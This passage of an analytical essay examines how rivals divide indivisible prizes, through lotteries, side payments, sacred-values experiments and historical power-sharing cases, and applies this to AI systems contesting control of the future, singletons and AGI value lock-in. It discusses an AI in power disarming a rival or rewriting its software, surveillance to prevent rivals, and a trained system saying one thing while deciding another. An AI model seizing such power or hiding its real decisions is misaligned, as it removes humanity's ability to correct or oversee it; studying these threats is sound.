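Elster thinks the reluctance has a deeper cause: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." According to a library summary of *The luck of the draw*, a book on decisions by lottery, such decisions similarly seem absurd because they are not based on reasons. Elster also cites the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who imagined a military commander telling a congressional inquiry that he had chosen a ruinous strategy by throwing dice. The strategy might have been sound, but that explanation would probably have ended his career. AI systems bargaining for themselves might not care how a draw looked, but a government that let an AI system stake the country's territory on a draw would still have to answer for the result.

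### Disputed odds and total loss

A and B might not agree to a lottery, because they may disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If A puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent and B puts its own at 70 per cent, A will want at least a 48 per cent chance in the draw and B at least 56 per cent, so no draw satisfies both. No split of a divisible prize would either. If B's estimate were 50 per cent, it would accept a 40 per cent chance, and any draw that gave A between 48 and 60 per cent would work. In general, the parties can find acceptable odds as long as their estimates add up to no more than 125 per cent. An even coin flip works whenever neither side rates its own chance of victory above 62.5 per cent.

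Clifton describes a way to narrow larger disagreements about the odds. One side reveals its military strength, including any secret technology, and the draw's odds are based on what it reveals. In return, the other side commits not to use those secrets against it. AI systems might instead let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. Both methods might settle the odds, but the first needs another binding promise before the draw.

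A more basic worry is that a lottery still leaves one side with nothing, which is why Harsanyi objected that it does not make an allocation equal. In the running example, B has a 60 per cent chance of getting nothing. War carries the same risk and leaves the winner with less, so this risk is no reason to refuse the lottery if war is the only alternative. It is a good reason to prefer a split when one is available, at least for a party that dislikes risk.

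However, the loser of a war might keep something, while the loser of the draw gets nothing. Suppose A would stop short of total victory and leave B with a remnant worth 10. B could then expect 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 from war, less than the 40 it expects from the draw. But a cautious B might still choose war, because war would never leave it with nothing. If that remnant can be separated from the rest of the prize, the agreement could guarantee it to the loser. Elster makes a related point about fairness, arguing that it makes more sense to guarantee people an actual minimum than a minimum on average.

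Such a guarantee would protect only the parties to the draw. If the stake were the whole future, everyone else would have to live with the result too, and they might find one of the possible winners far worse than the other. Elster rejects choosing representatives by drawing a ballot at random, partly because it could bring a "lunatic fringe" to power, a risk he finds unacceptable even if the chance is very small. In a draw between A and B, the worse of the two would have at least a 40 per cent chance of winning.

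## When do side payments work, and when do they make things worse?

With a side payment, the party that gives up the disputed prize gets something else in return, whereas the loser of a lottery gets nothing. In the running example, where war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, A can take the prize worth 100 and pay B any sum from 32 to 52. A payment of 32 leaves B exactly as well off as fighting would, and a payment of 52 does the same for A.

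### How can rivals set the price?

The parties still have to agree on the sum, and each has a reason to misstate how much it values the item. In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster proposed a sealed-bid method. Suppose the divorcing couple have equal claims to the car, which is worth $10,000 to her and $6,000 to him, and each bids honestly.

1. She has bid more, so she gets the car and pays half her bid, $5,000, into a pot.
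2. He takes half of his own bid, $3,000, out of the pot.
3. They split the remaining $2,000 equally.

She gets the car and pays him $4,000. Each ends up with $1,000 more than half of what the car is worth to them. But she can sometimes do better by bidding less than the car is worth to her. If she guessed that he would bid $6,000, she could bid $6,100 and pay only $3,025.

Business partners sometimes use a simpler rule, a buyout clause. One partner names a price for a half share, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If she doesn't know what the car is worth to him, she can protect herself by naming $5,000, which leaves her equally well off whether he buys or sells. If she does know, she can name $3,100, and he will still sell. He does badly under this rule if he is short of cash. If he could raise only $1,000, she could name $1,100 and he would have to sell, although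 his half is worth $3,000 to him.

When rivals can fight, a buyout also has to reflect their odds of winning. Suppose A and B both value the prize at 100. In a buyout based on equal claims, A pays B 50, which both prefer to war. But if A had a 0.7 chance of winning, war would be worth 56 to A after the costs of fighting. A would then pay no more than 44, so the buyout would have to be based on unequal claims.

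### Why would the payment hold?

Game Theory 101's argument for side payments depends on A having something valuable, apart from the stake, that B can count on getting.

Payment in advance gives B no reason to keep the peace afterwards, even though it looks safest for B. If A hands over 40 and takes the prize, B can keep the 40 and still expect 32 from a war, as long as its odds of winning have not changed. Instalments give B a reason to keep the peace, but A may stop paying simply because it can, and only B's ability to fight deters A from stopping.

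That deterrent weakens if the prize makes its holder stronger, as the hill overlooking B's land did. A could then reopen the deal and pay B less than B would have expected to get by fighting at the start. Instalments are therefore a poor way to buy out a rival's claim to something like a military base, unless someone else can enforce them.

### What could compensate for losing everything?

Finding something to pay with is hardest when the winner will control the whole future. Money is useful because other people will give you things for it. If A wins and controls all those things, B's money buys only what A allows.

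A could pay B before the contest is decided, but it may not have enough to offer. Suppose each receives half of the world's output for the next five years, and the winner then receives all of it for ever. Both value each year's output at 95 per cent of the previous year's. If all output from today onwards is worth 100, the first five years are worth about 23 and the rest about 77. B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 77, or about 25, from fighting over the later years. A's half of the first five years is worth only about 11, so A could not pay B enough even by giving up all of it.

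The result changes if the parties are impatient. If they valued each year at 80 per cent of the year before, A's half of the early output would be worth about 34, and B would need only about 10. A politician or company that cares mainly about the next few years might therefore sell its claim to the future, but a party that cares about distant generations probably could not get an acceptable price. Economic growth would make early payment even harder, because more of the value would come later.

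A could instead promise to pay out of its winnings. If A promises 40, B should accept only if it thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance of being paid. A promise of 52 would lower that threshold to about 62 per cent. If A promised more than that, keeping its word would leave it worse off than fighting. If AI systems could bind themselves to such promises, and A paid B in land or energy, then those resources were divisible all along, and only authority over them was indivisible.

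The parties may also value parts of the future differently. Suppose Earth accounts for 80 per cent of the stake's value to A but only 30 per cent to B, and everything else accounts for the remainder. If A takes Earth and B takes the rest, A gets 80 per cent of what it values and B gets 70 per cent, much more than either expects from war. Neither has to offer anything from outside the stake, because each gives up the part it values less. They could also divide time, with A controlling everything for the first thousand years and B afterwards, but B would have to trust A to hand over control. Dividing by place is easier because both sides can take possession at the same time.

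Offering B territory elsewhere in exchange for Earth will not work if B thinks the trade would be a betrayal, however large the offer. The holy places Hassner describes present the same difficulty because they have no substitute.

### People who refuse to name a price

Psychologists have studied people who are offended by an offer of payment. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. Trading such a value for money is a "taboo trade-off".

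In their first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either, so what counts as sacred depends on the group.

The second experiment divided 228 people among different versions of a story about a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on saving a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Outrage averaged 1.5 when he quickly saved the boy, 3.4 when he saved the boy after long thought, and 5.7 when he chose the hospital after long thought. In the other versions, he had to choose which of two children to save, and participants thought better of him if he took his time. Negotiators who carefully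 consider an offer of money for something sacred may therefore lose support at home, even if they turn it down.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Participants judged hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something important. A third saw only the basic deal, a third saw it with an added material benefit, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The settlers, refugees and students each judged two sets of deals, and the table shows one set for each population.

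| Participants | Their side gives up | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99 per cent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

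Everyone opposed the compromises, but some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees. Adding a material benefit reduced opposition among the other settlers and students, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

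Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and the odds that a refugee would report joy at a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of strong support for violence by about three quarters.

The concession to the settlers had little practical effect, because the basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees. It might still have been useful if it made later demands less likely. But Ginges and colleagues found that symbolic concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would succeed, which counts against this explanation. People on both sides seem to have cared whether their adversary had also given up something sacred.

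Nobody in the study had to turn down real money, and less anger does not mean that people would consent. But the samples were more informative than the student volunteers common in this field. Atran and Axelrod report in *Reframing Sacred Values* that the surveys used random samples of three populations and that the researchers also interviewed leaders. In one interview, a Hamas spokesman said that talks about the right of return could follow an Israeli apology for 1948.

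### How often does money backfire?

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), a team that included several of the same researchers, later found a narrower version of the effect among Iranians. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, they surveyed 1,997 people online, just over half of them living in Iran. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some participants also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

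In the experiment on nuclear energy, 14 per cent of participants said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Among them, adding the payment or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The fall in approval was only just significant on a one-sided test. A parallel experiment on nuclear weapons found no such effect, but only 75 people in it held the weapons programme sacred. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

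Whether a side payment backfires may depend less on how many people it offends than on whether those people can block the deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asked whether a study in Iran had overstated the importance of a fringe, and objected that it had no separate question about nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues included one in a later, larger study. They found that people who held the nuclear programme sacred tended to feel closer to the regime, and they argue that a minority can matter a great deal.

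Some people who say a thing is not for sale may be taking a bargaining position, or may hold a principle that they would give up if keeping it meant losing too much. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) use the term "pseudo-sacred" for issues that people treat as sacred only when they can do so without losing too much. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs, one as a logging company and the other as a Native American tribe defending sacred land. Beforehand, some students wrote passionately about their principles, while others described their approach.

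When both sides had good prospects in court, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the others. When both had poor prospects, writing about principles made no significant difference. This fits the costly-lottery model, in which a party with a good chance of winning a war has reason to refuse more offers. But the 21 per cent represents only about five pairs. The land was also not sacred to the students playing the tribe, so the experiment is better evidence of how negotiators use talk of principle than of how believers will act.

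Tests with real money have had mixed results. In *The price of your soul*, a brain-imaging study, participants could sell their stated choices for $1 to $100 each by signing a document that contradicted them. Most people sold some choices and kept others, even though signing did not bind them to anything. The offers were small, but some choices sold for as little as $1, so people were more attached to some than to others.

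The description of an offer can matter as much as its size. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine exchange or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Offering money to rehouse displaced families might therefore work even if offering the same sum as the price of their land would fail.

Sacred commitments can also weaken without any payment. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a small study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, found that participants became less willing to fight and die for both sacred and ordinary values after learning that their peers were less willing. However, this news also made them angrier when the value was sacred.

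### AI systems that bargain for people

These experiments matter most directly for AI systems that negotiate on behalf of people. A system might take a refusal to mean that its offer was too low and raise the sum, which would make absolutists on the other side more hostile. It might do better to find out what each side could give up that the other would recognise as a real loss. A government would probably have to make that concession itself, since people may see little sacrifice in an apology written by a machine.

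Systems that learn from human judgements raise a different problem. If raters react as people did to the hospital director, they will mark down an answer that carefully weighs a life against money and prefer one that refuses at once. A system trained on such ratings might become unwilling to make the trade, or it might learn only to say so while still making similar trades in its decisions. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may also contradict what they say about sacred values. We can't tell from their experiments whether a machine would become unwilling or only say that it was.

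The human results also don't suggest that an AI system with goals of its own would find payment insulting. A system whose only goal was to get as much energy as possible would presumably accept energy as compensation. The human results are relevant if such a system needs people's consent or has picked up their reactions in training.

An AI negotiator would also have to work out whether the other side's refusal was sincere. It could test this by raising its offer, which should soften a party that was only holding out for more. But if the refusal was sincere, the larger offer could increase support for violence.

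## How have rivals shared things that seemed impossible to share?

Owning a territory usually means holding several rights, such as the rights to tax it, judge its people, station soldiers there and keep others out. Rivals who could not split a place have sometimes divided these rights or taken turns holding them, and political parties have done the same with high office. The table lists ten disputes in which rivals tried this.

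| Disputed thing | Rivals | What they divided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Bishops of Urgell and counts of Foix | Taxes, courts and military service | Joint rule since 1278, now largely ceremonial |
| New Hebrides | Britain and France | Authority over settlers, by nationality | Joint rule from 1906 to 1980 |
| Pheasant Island | France and Spain | Time | Still alternates every six months |
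| Presidency of Colombia | Liberals and Conservatives | Terms of office, seats and public posts | Alternated from 1958 to 1974 |
| Israel's premiership | Leaders of rival parties | Time in office | Kept in 1986, broken in 2020 |
| Svalbard | Norway and other states | Norway has title, others have access | In force since 1925 |
| Antarctica | Seven claimant states | Access, with title left open | In force since 1961 |
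| Brčko | The two halves of Bosnia | Shared title, separate local government | In place since an award of 1999 |
| Church of the Holy Sepulchre | Six Christian communities | Rooms, hours and chores | Same basic rules since 1852 |
| Temple Mount | Israel and the Palestinians | No agreement | Talks failed in 2000 |

### Two rulers at once

Andorra, a small state in the Pyrenees, has two heads of state, the bishop of Urgell in Spain and the president of France. The arrangement grew out of a feudal war. *El pariatge d'Organyà (any 1233)* (Gascón Chopo, 2020) traces the violence to a marriage that joined two local noble families against the bishop's wishes. The count of Foix, who became the families' ally, sacked the bishop's cathedral in about 1196.

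The fighting lasted most of a century. In 1278 six mediators, including a canon acting for the Pope and two royal judges, helped the bishop and the count reach a settlement in the form of a binding arbitration. *Cosenyoriu asimètric* (Gascón i Chopo, 2019) sets out its terms. The two lords collected the annual tax in alternate years, and their bailiffs judged cases together. Each could call up Andorran men to fight, but not against the other lord. In 1288 they also agreed that neither would build fortresses in the valleys. The military terms kept either lord from using his share of Andorra to take the rest, the way A could use the hill in the earlier example.

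The lords got unequal shares. The bishop could collect at most 4,000 sous in his year, while the count had no limit and also took more of the income from the courts. In return, the count had to swear homage to the bishop as his feudal superior.

The kings of Aragon, who ranked above both lords, upheld the arrangement but also threatened it. In 1396 the count invaded Catalonia to claim the Aragonese crown for his wife, and the king took away his rights in Andorra until 1400. In 1512 another king seized the lands of the count's heirs and gave them to his wife, Germana. According to an eighteenth-century church history that Gascón cites, she declined Andorra because she would have had to swear homage to the bishop, who was her own vassal. All the lands she did take now belong to Spain.

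The historian Albert Villaró, in a lecture reported in alto.ad's *Historian* (2025), attributes Andorra's survival to a rough balance of power between the bishop, who had the Pope's support, and an increasingly powerful count. That is plausible, but the story of Germana suggests luck also played a part. Lords and churchmen often settled disputes by sharing control in the Middle Ages, and most of those arrangements have disappeared. The nearby town of Organyà had a similar agreement from 1233, but the crown took over the count's share and eventually absorbed the town.

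Andorra's joint rule also changed over time. The counts' heirs became kings of France, and the French president later inherited their role. Since 1993 sovereignty has belonged to the Andorran people. Under the *Constitution of Andorra*, in the University of Minnesota's copy, the two co-princes are "jointly and indivisibly" head of state, but an elected official must countersign many of their acts. One co-prince's signature is enough if the other cannot sign in time, or if the other has challenged a law and the constitutional court has upheld it. The office is easier to share now because it carries so little power.

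Britain and France shared far more power in the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu. Both had settlers there, and neither would leave the islands to the other. Under the 1906 convention, printed in the Pacific Islands Treaty Series (1906), each kept jurisdiction over its own nationals and neither could control the islands separately. People from other countries had six months to choose which of the two legal systems would apply to them. The two powers promised to build no fortifications, kept police divisions of equal strength and agreed to split any deficit in the joint budget equally. The 1914 agreement, in the FCDO's *Protocol respecting the New Hebrides* (1922), kept the principle that each power was sovereign over its own people.

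This equality had serious drawbacks. *New Hebrides Condominium* describes three administrations, one British, one French and one joint, with separate national medical, education and police services until changes began in 1978. The two powers planned a joint police barracks with matching wings and a joint prison next door, but built neither, according to the University of Auckland Library. The arrangement also disadvantaged islanders, whom the 1906 convention barred from becoming subjects or citizens of either power.

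To break ties, the two governments created a Joint Court with one British judge, one French judge and a president from a third country, whom the king of Spain would appoint. But in Papers Past's *Administration of Justice*, a 1924 press report, a clergyman complained that the president had been on leave in Spain for more than seven years. Spain's monarchy fell in 1931, and the post lapsed in 1939. Rivals who rely on a neutral party need one that will keep doing the job, and a way to replace it if it stops.

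Woodward (2014), in *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides*, recalls that Britain and France had apparently agreed to fly their flags at the same height. After the French moved their offices uphill, a French official telephoned to ask whether the British would mind a higher French flag. Woodward, then a junior official who had never heard of the agreement, approved it without consulting anyone. By then the two countries were long-standing allies with little reason to fight over the islands.

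Britain and France found it harder to end their joint rule of the New Hebrides than to continue it. According to ANU Press's description of the memoir, the British had difficulty convincing the French that they should agree on decolonisation. Neither could reform the islands' government alone, so each could block the other's plans to leave. The islands became independent in 1980, during a separatist revolt on the largest island.

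### Taking turns

France and Spain share Pheasant Island, an islet in a river on their border, by taking turns administering it for six months at a time. They signed a peace treaty there in 1659. The island covers less than 0.7 hectares and has no population to tax or recruit. A government that refused to hand it over would gain almost nothing and annoy a neighbour it trades with every day, so the arrangement needs no outside enforcer.

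Colombia came closer to the alternating kings that Fearon imagined. Its Liberal and Conservative parties had fought a civil conflict that killed perhaps 200,000 people, and in 1953 the army overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez. The parties then agreed to share government in a pact called the National Front. From 1958 to 1974 they alternated the presidency every four years and split the seats in congress and the public posts equally.

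Splitting the seats in Congress equally made the rotation safer. No president could pass a law with his own party's votes alone, so the party waiting for its turn always had some power. The Liberals, the stronger party, gave up a good deal for this. They won 58 per cent of the vote in the 1958 congressional election but took only half the seats. The common threat from the army may also have helped, since a party that broke the pact risked handing power back to the soldiers.

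The two parties shared the presidency until the pact ended on schedule, but the arrangement gave outsiders a reason to fight. Other parties could compete only by running candidates under a Liberal or Conservative label. In 1970, when it was the Conservatives' turn, the former military ruler Gustavo Rojas Pinilla ran as a Conservative and lost to the official candidate by 39.1 to 40.7 per cent. His supporters alleged fraud, and a new guerrilla movement, M-19, took its name from the date of the election.

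Israel shows how much can depend on the terms of the handover. After the 1984 election neither of the two largest parties could form a government alone, so they agreed that Shimon Peres would be prime minister for about two years and Yitzhak Shamir would follow him. The agreement was not legally binding, but Peres handed over the office in October 1986.

In 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz made a similar deal, with Netanyahu going first and Gantz due to take over in November 2021. This time parliament wrote rotation into Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution. If Netanyahu brought down the government early, Gantz would become prime minister at once, unless the government fell because parliament had failed to pass a budget. Netanyahu's party refused to support the two-year budget the agreement called for, parliament missed the deadline in December 2020, and the country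 went to an election with Netanyahu still in office.

The next government also had a rotation agreement, between Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid. When that government collapsed in 2022, Lapid became caretaker prime minister, as the agreement required, and held the office until December. Of the three deals, the informal one held, one formal one failed and the other formal one held in part. Three cases are too few to show that law makes no difference, but in 2020 the exception for the budget mattered more than the legal status of the promise.

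In the running example, suppose A and B take short, equal turns, so that each expects about 50. A will hand over the prize if it expects no more than 50 from fighting to keep it. War leaves 80 to the winner, so A's chance of winning must be no higher than 62.5 per cent. If A's turns were longer, so that it expected 60 from the rotation, it would still hand over the prize with a chance of winning as high as 75 per cent. As with repeated draws, if holding office raised A's chance to 90 per cent, A would break either arrangement unless it faced a penalty for staying on.

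### Leaving ownership whole, or leaving it open

Svalbard is a group of Arctic islands where people from several countries hunted, fished and mined coal before any state owned them. Between 1910 and 1914 Norway, Sweden and Russia discussed ruling the islands jointly, but they reached no agreement before the First World War. A treaty in 1920 gave Norway full sovereignty, but citizens of every country that signed have equal rights to fish, hunt and mine there. Norway can spend the taxes it raises on Svalbard only on the islands themselves, and nobody may build a naval base or fortification there.

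This arrangement is close to a side payment, except that the other states' compensation comes from the disputed territory itself. It worked well enough that the Soviet Union mined coal on Norwegian soil through the Cold War, and Russia continued afterward. It did not keep the islands out of the Second World War, when German warships destroyed settlements there. In 1944 the Soviet foreign minister pressed Norway to accept joint rule. States still dispute the surrounding seabed, which the treaty does not mention. In 2023 Norway's supreme court ruled that foreign fishing companies did not have equal rights to catch snow crab on the continental shelf outside the islands' territorial waters.

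In Antarctica, the rivals agreed not to decide who owned the land. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men trying to land supplies. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, no state has to give up its claim, but nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, so building a new base gives a state no better legal title. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time.

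Freezing the claims removes much of the reason to race for territory, but it did not make the rivals friendly. In 1982 Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands, which lie outside the treaty area, yet both stayed in the treaty and did not fight on the Antarctic continent. The two cases differ because the Falklands have permanent residents and Antarctica has none. Extracting anything from under the ice is also expensive, and a separate agreement has banned mining there since 1998. The arrangement may be harder to maintain if minerals become worth the cost of extraction.

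### An outside judge or a frozen routine

The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, but the negotiators could not agree on Brčko. The town sits on a narrow strip that connects the two halves of the Serb part, Republika Srpska. The other part, the Bosniak-Croat Federation, wanted it as a route north to the Sava river. Any border that gave one side its connection would have cut the other's.

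The parties left the decision to a tribunal with one arbitrator from each side and an American lawyer presiding. His decision was final if no two of the three agreed. In 1999 he ruled that both parts of Bosnia would hold the whole district in common, but neither would govern it. A local government would run it, and neither side's army would be present there. An international supervisor could overrule local officials, and peacekeepers remained in the country.

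The award also allowed the tribunal to penalize a side that seriously obstructed it by placing the district under the other side's exclusive control. Each side therefore keeps a share it can forfeit, which addresses the problem of a loser with nothing more to lose. The district has survived since the supervisor suspended his work in 2012, but the tribunal still exists, so it is hard to know how the district would fare if nobody could enforce the award.

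Six communities share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, which many Christians believe contains the tomb of Jesus. They follow rules that the Ottomans confirmed in 1852. Custom determines who may use which chapel at what hour, who cleans which step and who lights which lamp. Two Muslim families look after the key and the door. The rules leave the dispute over who is right unresolved and require each community to keep doing what it did before, so a community that cleans a new step can seem to be claiming it.

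Monks still sometimes fight, as Greeks and Armenians did in 2008, and repairs can wait for decades. British engineers put steel supports around the shrine over the tomb in 1947, but the communities did not begin a full restoration until 2016, a year after Israeli police briefly closed the shrine as unsafe. The rules have lasted through Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli rule because the communities could appeal to a government stronger than any of them. The government could not always restrain their foreign patrons. France supported the Catholics and Russia the Orthodox, and their quarrel over holy places helped cause the Crimean War, which began in 1853.

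### Why Camp David failed

In July 2000, US President Bill Clinton brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David to negotiate a final peace. One of the hardest questions was who should be sovereign over Jerusalem's Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. It is the holiest site in Judaism and one of the holiest in Islam.

The parties already shared the use of the site. Since 1967 a Muslim trust had run it day to day, while Israel controlled security. American negotiators suggested building on this by making the Palestinians custodians of the site and leaving Israel with a residual form of sovereignty. They also explored splitting the site vertically, with different authorities above and below the ground. The Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, rejected any form of Israeli sovereignty over the site. In December Clinton offered Palestinian sovereignty over the compound and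 Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall below it. One version of this offer would have required both sides to consent to any digging underneath. Talks ended the next month without a deal.

Jerusalem alone cannot explain the failure at Camp David, because refugees, borders and security also divided the parties, and participants disagree about what each side offered. But the Antarctic claimants could leave ownership open because they were not trying to end their dispute, whereas the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, wanted a declaration that the conflict was over. That demand forced both sides to say who owned a place they had been sharing, however tensely, without agreeing on the answer. A powerful mediator could propose ways to divide authority but could not make the parties accept them.

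### Small prizes and strong guarantors

The less a prize is worth, the smaller the penalty needed to deter a rival from seizing it. The damage to relations with Spain is more than enough to stop France from seizing Pheasant Island. When the stakes were larger, something else usually made the parties keep their agreement. In Colombia, the party waiting its turn in power held half the seats in congress. Brčko had peacekeepers and a tribunal, and the monks in Jerusalem were subject to a government.

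These cases can help us understand how sharing arrangements work, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a new one is to last. Historians write about Andorra partly because it survived, while an agreement that lasted two years in some other valley may have left no record. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because rivals tend to try awkward arrangements only after easier settlements have failed.

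These arrangements are also poor precedents for sharing control of the future. In every one that lasted, each party had something that the other could not take by breaking the deal. France would still have had an army if Spain had kept the island, and Colombia's Liberals would still have had voters, seats and money during a Conservative presidency. If advanced AI systems took turns at supreme authority, the one in office might be able to disarm the one waiting.

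Shorter turns would help only if the holder gained strength slowly. Suppose each month in office raised A's chance of winning a war by 3 percentage points, starting from 60 per cent. With a rotation worth 60 to A, its chance would reach the 75 per cent limit after five months, so its turns would have to be shorter than that. B would also have to be able to undo A's gains during its own turn, because otherwise they would build up. An AI system that could copy itself widely or rewrite the other's software might pass the limit within days, and no later turn would reverse its gains.

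## Is control of the future one prize or many?

France and Spain can take turns on Pheasant Island because neither needs it. Control of the future might also be shared, although it sounds like a prize that leaves the loser with nothing worth having. It covers several things that a single winner would hold together but negotiators might separate. One is supreme authority, the power to overrule everyone else and to stop anyone from taking that power away. Control also includes the power to fix the rules and values that bind everyone, and the use of resources, which means land, energy and computers today and perhaps other star systems later.

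| Way of dividing | Supreme authority | Binding rules and values | Use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | Only if neither side can reach the other | Yes for local rules, no for rules meant to hold everywhere | Yes |
| By subject | Partly, since someone must decide which subject a dispute belongs to | Yes, if the sides care most about different rules | Yes, if they want different materials |
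| By time | Only if the holder will hand over | Not once the rules are permanent | Yes for land and machines, no for fuel |
| By veto | Yes, at the risk of deadlock | Yes, for blocking rules a side cannot accept | Poorly, because a veto leaves resources idle |
| By voting weight | Yes, but a side with a secure majority holds all of it | Partly, since each vote still has one winner | Yes, as shares of the income |

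Authority is the hardest of the three to share. If A ran all industry and B ran all defence, someone would still have to decide which of them controlled a mining robot that could also serve as a weapon, and whoever had the final say would outrank them both.

The parties may want supreme authority mainly to protect their values and resources. In that case, they could give it to an office that neither controls and divide everything else. Suppose each party values the whole prize at 100, and 10 of that comes from being in charge for its own sake. If neither gets that 10 and they split the remaining 90 at 60 to 40, A has 54 and B has 36, which is more than the 48 and 32 they expect from war. If being in charge accounted for 30, the same deal would give them 42 and 28, and both would rather fight. Both prefer the deal to war only if being in charge accounts for less than 20, the amount a war would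 destroy.

### One authority, many beneficiaries

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and that controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

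A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, if it coordinates the whole world and people can enforce it. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", because it could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, and the people living under it might hardly notice it.

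A and B could therefore create a singleton by treaty. Each would govern its own territory, and a common enforcer would stop either from attacking the other. There would be a single top authority but no single winner, as long as neither side could command the enforcer on its own. If A could, it would in effect have won, regardless of the treaty's terms.

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to settle space. One created in advance could also share benefits more equally than one that a technological leader imposed. But nobody could correct a bad singleton. When a state fails today, its people can leave, and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example. Partly for such reasons, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one, provided they did not fight constantly.

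A singleton could also result from a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, defines this as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. The holder might use this lead to build a singleton, but could also choose to give power back. States could also form a singleton by agreement without anyone having such a lead. The first developer's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI progresses and how few actors share in that progress.

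### How values could become permanent

Rulers have always lost control eventually, because they die, their successors change course or their rivals catch up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution run by AGI could avoid all three. They call a feature of the world locked in when people were once quite uncertain how it would turn out in the long run but have since become much less so. Global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might hold becomes much smaller, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that range.

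This definition depends on what will probably happen, so a dictator who could free the world but never will has still locked it in. It also allows for several values, since the smaller set may contain more than one. An older definition by Riedel, reported in *What is lock in*, ties lock-in more closely to a single ruler. Under it, an AGI singleton with stable values locks those values in.

Storing the values is the easiest step. The Bible preserves too little of its writers' views to show what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution could instead store whole digital minds and restart them to judge each new case. Extra copies would protect the data. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of error, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. These figures assume the errors are independent,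 so the institution would also keep copies far enough apart that one earthquake could not damage them all.

Making sure that the institution keeps acting on those values is harder. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who have goals of their own. AGI systems could replace those soldiers and officials if developers solve the alignment problem by learning to build systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Even then, a system's goals might drift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If preventing drift mattered enough, the institution could also ban the philosophical inquiry that might cause it.

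The institution would also have to keep rivals from overthrowing it. A premise of the argument is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run enough loyal AGI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving for parts of space beyond its control.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid but are less certain about alignment and drift, because they can't identify every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology to do so. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless aliens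 interfere.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) builds on this argument and adds further mechanisms, several of which could work without a world ruler. People who never died could stay in power with the values they began with. People could also choose the values of the beings they created, most of whom would probably be AI systems. Believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would change their beliefs. Once society had made every major invention, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. And if star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely.

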